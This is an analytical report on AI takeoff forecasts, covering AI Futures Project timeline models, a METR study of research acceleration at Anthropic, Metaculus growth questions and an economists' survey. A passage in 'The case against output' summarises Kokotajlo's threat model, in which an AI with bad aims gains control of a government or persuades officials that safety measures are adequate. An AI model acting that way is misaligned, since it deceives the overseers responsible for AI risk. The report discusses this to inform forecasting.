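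After that point, the most important input is *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less once a company can write experiments more quickly than its chips can run them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it still helps when chips are scarce.

Taste alone could make progress accelerate if it improved faster than new ideas became harder to find. In the median simulation it doesn't, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17%, each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, and that ratio was the median assumption behind AI 2027. (Davidson's formula gives a ratio of 1.2 when r is about 0.8, though his doublings are of software efficiency.) The company's stock of chips also keeps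 growing in the model, so a takeoff can be fairly quick even without acceleration from taste.

No one has measured AI's research taste over a long period, so the forecasters estimated its rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. This is a rather indirect way to estimate the quantity that determines the length of the takeoff.

### The model's probabilities for takeoff length

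Lifland published probabilities that superintelligence would arrive within one year and within three years of the automated coder. The last column extrapolates from those two points along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

| Lifland, December 2025 | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 5 years, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 26% | 43% | 51% |
| Overall view | 30% | 60% | 74% |

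For the overall view, the sum is

$$60 + 30 \times \frac{\ln(5/3)}{\ln 3} \approx 74$$

The 74% figure is extrapolated beyond the last published point, so it is less reliable than the interpolated figures for Metaculus or Davidson. It is too high if the curve flattens after three years, but the correct figure can't be below 60%.

Lifland raised the three-year figure by 17 points, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to matter than software improvements do, but three years might be enough. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to switch to kinds of research that need fewer chips. Kokotajlo likewise moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

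The interval also starts before AGI, with an automated coder that might be mediocre at everything except programming. A top-expert-dominating AI is already much of the way to superintelligence, so the step from AGI to superintelligence should take less time than the whole interval. Lifland's December views therefore imply a probability above 60%, and perhaps above 74%, that this step takes under 60 months.

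Both figures depend heavily on judgement. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He thought disputes about how to model a takeoff mattered more than the value of any one parameter, and he didn't expect much evidence on takeoff speed within the next year.

### Earlier dates in April and August

The group revised its forecasts several times during 2026. These are the median dates for the automated coder:

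| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April revision | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came mostly from faster progress on METR's tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. The median forecasts for AGI moved earlier by about a year and a half.

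In August the group added a method that doesn't require anyone to guess the right time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

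$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and gives a date of May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A METR experiment had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low because programmers who valued AI most were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees had reported an average of 4 in a company survey.

The August revision also changed the takeoff part of the model. A company has to train a new system before it can benefit from better training methods, and the earlier version ignored this delay. Including it made very fast takeoffs less likely, although the same revision moved the dates for automated coding earlier.

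### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, algorithms, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

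The main public evidence is an index that merges many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found no bottleneck in chips, data or algorithms that looked likely to stop progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

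People still directed most of the work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported early signs that this might change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an article adapted from a podcast about recursive self-improvement (RSI), reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, did almost none of the company's research from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time and seeing which worked. With enough chips, testing many ideas this way can partly replace good judgment about which ones to try.

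### The evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

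According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord offered the strongest criticism of the public part. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates a speed-up of about 1.4. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

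Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were the main part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR reports that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. That is a fair answer to the charge that METR relied on one graph, but outsiders can't evaluate the redacted evidence. The graph also depends on private data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

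There are some reasons to trust METR's account. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's AI, and it criticized the company in public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged Anthropic's August risk report to have understated the acceleration. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as twice the earlier rate of progress, with AI as a plausible cause. Some speed-up seems very likely, but whether it is nearer 1.4 or 2 times depends largely on the redacted material.

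### How a doubling became 1.7

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure follows from METR's two main numbers. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

In August, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, which was Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress is also a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on chips as well as labour. By this measure, Lifland and colleagues put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. (In August they had judged events to be moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but that comparison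 covered many of its predictions, not only the speed-up in research.)

The size of the surprise depends on the disputed measurement. With Ord's 1.4, the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of about 1.3, and METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4. At the lower end, there might be little for the model to explain.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

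| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the labour speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up gained per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
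| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The three dates extrapolated from taste, reported labour speed-up and automation levels leave out the further acceleration that automation would cause, so they could be too late. Employees may overstate how much AI helps them, which would make the date based on reported speed-up too early.

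The filtered model gives the earliest date, partly because of how the filter works. Simulations that reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 are rare, and they tend to combine several aggressive assumptions. In the median simulation that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. If METR's estimate is too high, the filter selects the wrong simulations.

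Davidson's toy model reaches superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that AI software can keep accelerating without more chips. The main open question about r is whether that assumption is true, so the result can't be used as evidence that a takeoff would be fast.

All six dates fall within about a year and a half of one another. This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would provide, because most of the methods draw on data from one company and several use METR's estimate directly. An error in either would shift many of the dates in the same direction.

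After weighing these results, all the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Before the update, Kokotajlo, who expected these milestones soonest, had given a superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### An earlier start and a shorter takeoff

An earlier date for the superhuman researcher doesn't by itself shorten the step that follows. If AI systems in 2026 were simply closer to automating research than the forecasters had believed, every milestone moves earlier and the gaps between them stay the same. The later gaps also shrink if a given amount of automation speeds up research more than the forecasters had assumed.

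Lifland and colleagues tried various changes to their model to explain the surprise but reached no strong conclusions. One of their extrapolations suggests shorter gaps, because the speed-up from AI seems to have been growing by a larger factor with each point on the capabilities index. Shorter gaps would make a fast takeoff more likely, but the evidence covers only about a year.

In the original model, early superhuman coding and fast takeoffs tend to occur together. Among simulations with superhuman coding in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened faster than the AI 2027 model's median assumption, compared with 17% of all simulations. But part of that correlation was an assumption built into the model. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was right, since a later takeoff could be extremely fast if companies had accumulated far more chips by then.

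The date of superintelligence is more informative than the date of AGI. If top-expert-dominating AI has not arrived by December 2026, any superintelligence that exists by December 2031 must have followed it within 60 months. A forecaster's probability of superintelligence by then is therefore a lower bound on their probability of a fast takeoff. According to Rodriguez, Shlegeris gives about a one-in-three chance that companies build superintelligence within a year, so his probability of a fast takeoff must be at least that high. It is presumably much higher, because the takeoff could also start later or last longer than a year.

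In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the November evidence that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Mowshowitz similarly reads the trend as putting full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He was less surprised than most because six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

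Whether the speedup compounds matters a great deal. METR found that in the twelve months to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as would have taken two years at the old rate. The table starts from that pace and varies how long each further two years' worth of progress would take compared with the last.

| Time for each two years of progress | Progress within the next 60 months, at the old rate |
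|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | without limit, after 12 months |
| 10% shorter than the last | about 15 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 20% longer than the last | about 7 years |

The first row shows the kind of compounding behind the most dramatic forecasts, and we can't tell it apart from the other rows based on one year's doubling. But the third row would also be a very large change. Rodriguez compares two years of progress at the old rate to the change from the Claude of late 2023, a chatbot that couldn't process images, to a system that could work alone on software for more than 30 hours. Five more steps of that size after AGI would probably be enough for superintelligence, even with no further acceleration. However, the old rate included rapid growth in computing, so all these figures would be lower if that growth slowed.

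The dispute over METR's number therefore matters less for the 60-month question than for the group's 2027 dates. A steady 1.4-fold speed-up would still produce seven years of progress in five years.

### Where AI still lacks judgement

In METR's next publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks that take people far longer than those in METR's original set. The original results had shown time horizons doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the horizon is now 30 hours (an assumed figure) and keeps doubling every four months, it would reach one working year (2,000 hours) in about 24 months, in late 2028. Kokotajlo's April requirement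 was a one-year horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, which would take longer still. The trend therefore implies a later date than most of the methods that the group used in November.

METR also tested work where success is hard to check. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

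Designing an evaluation takes something close to research taste, so this result is hard to reconcile with the filtered simulations, in which AI typically had the taste of a median researcher by September. Evaluation design is only one kind of research, and METR tested public models, which are weaker than the ones companies use internally. Still, the February 2027 date looks too early on this evidence. If taste keeps lagging behind coding, AI could automate programming years before it automates research, which would lengthen the interval that starts with the automated coder. The step from AGI to superintelligence might not take longer, because AI can't count as AGI by the group's definition until its judgement has caught up.

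### If someone slows down

The group's August forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible, and its November forecasts assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

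A slowdown before AGI would delay the start of a takeoff without necessarily making it longer. If companies kept buying chips during a pause in research, the takeoff could even be faster once it began, for the reason Kokotajlo gave. A slowdown between AGI and superintelligence would lengthen the takeoff directly, but only a long one would push it past the 60-month threshold. If that step would otherwise take one year, the delay would have to exceed four years.

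Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a fast takeoff has a 75% probability if nobody intervenes and 40% if governments or companies restrain AGI. With a 30% chance of such restraint, the overall probability is

$$0.7 \times 75 + 0.3 \times 40 \approx 65$$

or ten points less than the forecast that assumes no slowdown. Someone who considers long restraint more likely should subtract more.

Mowshowitz stresses that the companies could choose to stop, or that others could stop them. KSL reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. METR was inside the company at the time, measuring progress at about twice the old rate. Since crossing its own threshold, Anthropic has said only that it is evaluating the implications. It had planned to have better protection against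 theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by that point, but neither would delay a takeoff by several years.

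## Metaculus questions on economic growth after AGI

The AI Futures Project measures a takeoff by what AI can do, while some Metaculus questions measure it by world output and have much less dramatic forecasts. In mid-2026 the median forecast for world growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, about two and a half times today's rate. The quartiles imply roughly a 15% chance of explosive growth (30% or more) at that point. But Metaculus forecasters also gave about a 63% chance that superintelligence would follow weak AGI within five years.

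### What the three questions ask

Question 26249, *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024), is about the growth rate of world output. It is part of Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions that are conditional on AGI not having caused human extinction, unless otherwise stated. "AGI" is not qualified in the title, but it most likely means strong AGI, the version with the two-hour Turing test and the model car task. A forecaster who had weak AGI in mind would be forecasting for a date about three years earlier, when less would have changed.

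The assumption about extinction makes little difference to these forecasters, who give extinction within five years of AGI a 1% chance. The person who announced the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, personally put the probability of doom at around 60%. The assumption matters more to anyone that pessimistic, because the growth forecast covers only some of the futures they expect.

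Question 7018, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021), asks how many years will pass between the development of strong AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in every previous year. Comparing with every previous year rules out a rebound from a recession. The answer is negative if the jump in output comes before strong AGI. The question assumes that both will happen.

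Question 3477, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (2020), asks whether growth will reach 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. The 2022 Metaculus essay calls the question's own criteria for human-level AI fairly strict and apparently consistent with strong AGI. The crowd's probability was 67% in February 2022 and 60% in 2025. The middle half of individual forecasts in 2025 ran from 36% to 75%, so forecasters disagreed about whether such growth was likely.

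| Question and date | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26249, October 2024 | 25 | 3.4% | 9.3% | 20.4% |
| 26249, June 2025 | 32 | 3.9% | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 26249, October 2025 | 33 | 3.5% | 8.6% | 19.2% |
| 26249, mid-2026 | 35 | 3.4% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| 7018, March 2025 | 63 | −1.9 years | 4.0 years | 14.8 years |
| 7018, October 2025 | 65 | −1.6 years | 3.4 years | 13.9 years |
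| 7018, July 2026 | 69 | – | 3.35 years | – |

In June 2025 the upper quartile for growth was 23.3%, so the crowd gave less than one chance in four to 30%. It also gave a 2.5% chance to growth above 100%. Interpolating between those two points on a logarithmic scale gives

$$25 - 22.5 \times \frac{\ln(30/23.3)}{\ln(100/23.3)} \approx 21$$

or about 21% for explosive growth. With the mid-2026 upper quartile of 11.6% and the same 2.5% tail, the result is 15%. That is probably a little high, since the tail is likely to have shrunk along with the quartile.

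Even the median of 7.4% would exceed the highest world growth in any of the previous sixty years, which was 6.6% according to the essay. An economy growing at 7.4% doubles in just under ten years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

### A median that assumes the jump happens

The short median on question 7018, about three years after AGI, is conditional on the jump in growth happening, so it doesn't indicate how likely the jump is. Someone who gives the jump a 5% chance of ever happening, but expects it two years after AGI if it does happen, should answer "two years". Someone who is certain that the jump will come after two years should give the same answer.

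In 2022, the median forecast on question 7018 was 3.6 years after strong AGI, which forecasters expected in 2055. But a separate question asked for the first year in which world output would exceed its previous peak by 30%, without assuming that this would ever happen. Its median at the time was 2127, more than 70 years after the expected date of strong AGI, and forecasters gave a 33% chance that such growth would not happen before 2199.

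To reconcile these, the essay multiplies the 67% from question 3477 by the 75% chance of strong AGI by 2090. That gives about a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2105, about two decades before the median on the separate question. This is decent agreement for dates so far ahead. A question about peak growth before 2100 fits less well, because it implied only a 30% chance of reaching 30% growth.

Question 7018 also allows for a jump before AGI. In March 2025, the probability of this was about a third, based on linear interpolation between the lower quartile and the median, whereas in 2022 both quartiles were after AGI. A jump before AGI makes sense if AI can transform much of the economy before any single system passes the robotics test. The crowd also gave a 4.9% chance to a jump more than 50 years before AGI, which is harder to defend. No such jump had happened by March 2025, so AGI would have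 to arrive after 2075 and growth would have to reach 25% decades earlier without it. Hardly anyone can believe that, and the figure more likely comes from forecasters who didn't look closely at the tails of their curves.

### Can the answers all be right?

Taken at face value, the mid-2026 Metaculus medians put superintelligence in January 2030, strong AGI in November 2030 and world economic growth of 7.4% in late 2035. Nearly six years after AI matched the best humans in every field, the world economy would be growing at about the rate of a fast-growing middle-income country.

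This could still be a coherent view. Davidson's model, for example, limits the gain from cognitive labour alone to about a fourfold rise in output. That is growth of about 7% a year if spread over twenty years, or 32% a year over five. Someone who accepted that limit could expect either rate, depending on how quickly they thought businesses would adopt AI.

In the same series, the median forecast for the share of the US population in employment five years after AGI was 39.7%, compared with just under 60% today. If AI took over the lost jobs and did only the same amount of work, output would not rise. Large job losses are therefore compatible with moderate growth, and the low growth figure needn't mean that forecasters expect AI to have little effect.

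The three growth questions are harder to reconcile with one another. On question 7018 in March 2025, about 75% of the probability was on a jump within 15 years of AGI (or before it), and about 53% on a jump within five. If question 3477 is right that growth reaches 30% within 15 years with a probability of 60%, the jump must have an overall probability of at least 60/75, or 80%. The chance that it happens by the fifth year is then

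$$0.80 \times 53 \approx 42$$

per cent. But in June 2025 question 26249 implied only a 24% chance of growth above 25% five years after AGI.

Any two of these forecasts are compatible. Growth could be modest after five years and explosive after twelve, which is consistent with 26249 and 3477 but not with the early jump in 7018. Or any jump could come early but have less than an even chance of happening, which makes 60% on 3477 too high. All three could hold if growth tended to jump for a year or two and then fall back, though few people who expect explosive growth describe it that way.

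A more ordinary explanation may be the word "average" in the title of question 26249. Some forecasters may have taken it to mean growth in the fifth year, and others the average over all five. If growth stays at 3% for four years and reaches 25% in the fifth, the average is

$$(1.03^4 \times 1.25)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 7.1\%$$

which is close to the mid-2026 median. On that reading, a forecaster who answered 7.4% might well expect the economy to be taking off by the fifth year. The 15% would then be the chance that growth averages 30% for five years in a row, which would multiply output by 3.7. That is a much harder condition than a single explosive year.

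### Thirty-five people

The two questions also drew different groups of forecasters. By mid-2026, 357 people had forecast the time from weak AGI to superintelligence and 35 had forecast economic growth, so at most a tenth of the first group had answered both questions. People who find superintelligence plausible may be more drawn to the first question, and people with some background in economics to the second. If so, the contrast between 63% and 15% is partly a disagreement between two groups, although the site presents both forecasts as the views of one community.

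The growth question has so few forecasters that a few lapsed or revised forecasts could account for much of the drop in its upper quartile, which fell from 19.2% to 11.6% between October 2025 and mid-2026 as the number of forecasters rose by two. The question had 25 forecasters by October 2024, three months after it opened, and only ten more joined over nearly two years. Metaculus automatically withdraws forecasts on this question after about 14 months unless forecasters reaffirm them, so those from the opening week could have lapsed in September 2025.

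The fall in the forecast may also be reasonable, because the median date for strong AGI moved from 2033 to 2030 over the same months, and an earlier AGI would arrive in a world with fewer chips, power plants and robots. Forecasts of world output per person fell too. The figures beside Metaculus' *What will be the real world GDP on the year AGI is* (2020) give a median of $30,400 in October 2025, and the median was $25,700 in mid-2026. But that question had only 17 or 18 forecasters, many of them probably the same people, so it adds little evidence.

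The forum announcement advises examining how forecasters are reasoning on some long-term questions before giving their numbers much weight. On a question about geopolitics next month, its author would mostly defer to the community prediction. The advice is sensible but hard to follow for question 26249, because it had only three comments in mid-2026.

In October 2025, 92 people answering WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020) gave a 43% chance that world output would double within some four-year period before 2050. This estimate isn't conditional on AGI, so it is roughly what one would expect from people who give AGI a good chance of arriving by the mid-2030s and explosive growth about a 60% chance within the following 15 years. In Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which uses Christiano's test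 of takeoff speed, 221 forecasters gave a 57% chance that a four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling.

These answers suggest that Metaculus users really do expect AI capability to advance quickly and are much less sure that economic output will follow soon. The size of the gap is much less reliable, because it depends on about three dozen people and on how they interpreted one word.

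### The case against output

Daniel Kokotajlo argued, well before AI 2027, that world output is a poor measure of both AI timelines and takeoff speed. In his view, the important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return. But the two may require different capabilities and follow them after different delays, so there is no particular reason for them to happen at the same time.

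He gives several ways the decisive change could come before economic growth speeds up. Speeding up the whole economy takes AI that is cheaper than human workers, as well as new products, factories and robots. Gaining control of a government might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with bad aims might not need to seize anything, because it could gain time by persuading officials that existing safety measures were adequate, as many respected people would already be saying. Rival states might also keep their best AI to themselves and off the market.

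Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was fairly clear whose empires would shape the following centuries. World output was still close to its old trend and didn't accelerate noticeably until around 1850. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect. The analogy supports his claim about the order of events, but it is little evidence about a takeoff of under 60 months, since the conquests took about two centuries.

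A more extreme version comes from Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Replying to Christiano, he wrote that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe, with no period of explosive growth before it.

### The case for an observable test

Christiano thinks growth is a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. If he is right that somewhat weaker AI will already have a large impact, growth should pick up before the most powerful systems arrive. Kokotajlo's scenarios are most likely if weaker AI doesn't have this impact, either because companies hoard it or because there is too little time for anyone to deploy it.

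Output also has the advantage that AI companies can't announce it themselves. In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella* (2025), Microsoft's chief executive dismissed companies' own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed world growth of 10% as the real benchmark. The median forecaster on question 26249 expects growth to be somewhat below that five years after AGI. Kokotajlo prefers measures such as whether there are warning signs before a disaster, how many projects are near the frontier and how strange the world has become. As he says, these are closer to what he cares about, but people who disagreed about takeoff speed beforehand could use them and still disagree afterwards about whether it had been fast.

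In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. Official US statistics decide the result. To prevent disputes, the terms exclude rebounds from recessions and count only humans in the population.

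The odds imply a probability of 20%, though the side betting on explosive growth should think the true chance is higher, and the other side should think it is lower. People who expect explosive growth also have reason to demand generous odds, since money may be worth less to them in a much richer world and they couldn't collect after a catastrophe. Their actual probability could therefore be well above 20%. The bet's time limit also includes the wait for AGI. If strong AGI arrived on its Metaculus median date of November 2030, the economy would have only about three years to respond before the bet ended.

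An earlier bet covers the case where output statistics miss the change. According to the blog post *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders agreed to count any year before 2043 in which either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak. The energy condition makes the test more robust, because data centres and automated factories need power even if governments fail to measure what they produce. The test would still miss a takeover by an AI that didn't need such growth in output or energy use.

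These tests are therefore much better at confirming a takeoff than at ruling one out. Growth of 25% or 30% would be very hard to explain without transformative AI. Growth of 3% five years after AGI could mean that progress had stalled, but it could also mean that superintelligence existed and few people were allowed to use it, or that the world was in the early part of one of Kokotajlo's scenarios.

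## Economists and forecasters on growth if AI advances rapidly

Only 35 people had answered the Metaculus question about growth five years after AGI, and the site doesn't show how many of them know much economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put similar questions to 69 economists and four other groups. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s even if AI could outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. That is far below explosive growth, and only one percentage point more than the economists expected overall.

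The study is probably the best available evidence on what economists expect from very capable AI. It is much weaker evidence about a takeoff of under 60 months, mainly because none of its questions cover the five years after its most advanced scenario.

### Who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had five groups:

- 69 economists, most of whom the researchers found through publications on AI, growth or technological change, or through the top 100 economics institutions
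- 27 AI industry professionals, from companies that build frontier models and from well-funded startups
- 25 AI policy researchers at US think tanks and similar organizations
- 38 superforecasters
- 401 members of the American public, from an online survey panel

Karger and colleagues mostly combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

The survey took about eight hours on average, and economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour. Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing, and the best explanations won prizes. They therefore had far more reason to think about their answers than the AI researchers who filled in the AI Impacts surveys.

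However, only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (3%) finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. To compensate, the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. This lowered the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to the headline figure of 3.5%.

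### Three versions of 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, but it rarely finds new ways to solve difficult problems. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days, run most of a customer service department and draft a publishable novel. Robots can load a dishwasher as quickly as people do.

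In the rapid scenario, autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. A single AI agent can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts. Other agents can run the publishing house and the studio as capably as highly competent chief executives. Robots can do housework in any home in the world, and can fix the plumbing if it breaks while they are washing dishes.

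This is roughly AGI with capable robots. It may fall short of superintelligence because most of the examples match the best humans rather than greatly exceeding them, although the speed of research is clearly superhuman.

The instructions told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used. Regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep businesses from using AI for everything it can do. A capability counts once some AI system can do the task as reliably as a professional, at a computing cost no higher than the professional's salary for the same time.

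On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%, which makes the chance of at least moderate progress 61.4%. The question was slightly indirect because it asked which scenario a panel of experts will most often choose at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress. Respondents saw the average answer from an earlier group of experts, who had expected 22.3% of such a panel to choose the rapid scenario.

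The probability given to slow progress already looks too high. That scenario describes AI that rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. A panel could still pick the slow scenario in 2030 if robots lagged badly, because each scenario covers robotics as well as problem-solving.

### The growth forecasts

Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected US growth of 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Growth over the previous five years had averaged 2.4%. The forecast for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts the study uses for comparison, most of which are around 2%.

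The table shows the forecasts that assume rapid progress. The last column gives the medians of the respondents' own 10th and 90th percentiles, so it shows how uncertain a typical respondent was. The second-to-last column shows how much respondents' central forecasts differed.

| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Median growth, 2025–2029 | Median growth, 2045–2049 | Middle half of central forecasts, 2045–2049 | Typical 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–2049 |
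|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.0% to 4.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.1% to 10.0% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 2.6% to 5.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.1% to 7.0% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The median forecast among economists and AI experts together is 4.0% annual growth in the late 2040s, about the same as average US growth between 1951 and 1973. The population grows more slowly now, so growth per person would be higher than it was then.

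The economists' overall forecast fits their conditional ones. Their medians for 2045–2049 were 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.8 + 0.140 \times 3.5 \approx 2.6$$

which is close to 2.5%. It is therefore consistent to expect large advances in AI and ordinary growth, as long as one also believes that large advances add only a point or so to growth.

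No group's median is close to 30%, but some individuals expected much faster growth than the medians suggest. At least a quarter of the AI experts had a central forecast of 10% or more for the late 2040s, and about a quarter gave at least a 10% chance of growth reaching around 16%. The percentiles can also hide a belief that explosive growth is possible. Someone who gives it an 8% chance and otherwise expects a normal economy could truthfully report 5% growth as their 90th percentile. A probability of explosive growth therefore can't be derived from the study, though it suggests that the typical economist would put it below 10%.

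The labour market forecasts are more dramatic. The labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% when the survey ended. The median economist expected it to be 58.3% in 2050 overall and 55.0% after rapid progress. With slow progress it would fall to 59.2%, mostly because the population is ageing. The gap of 4.2 percentage points between slow and rapid progress is about 11 million people at today's population, which the study rounds to 10 million lost jobs.

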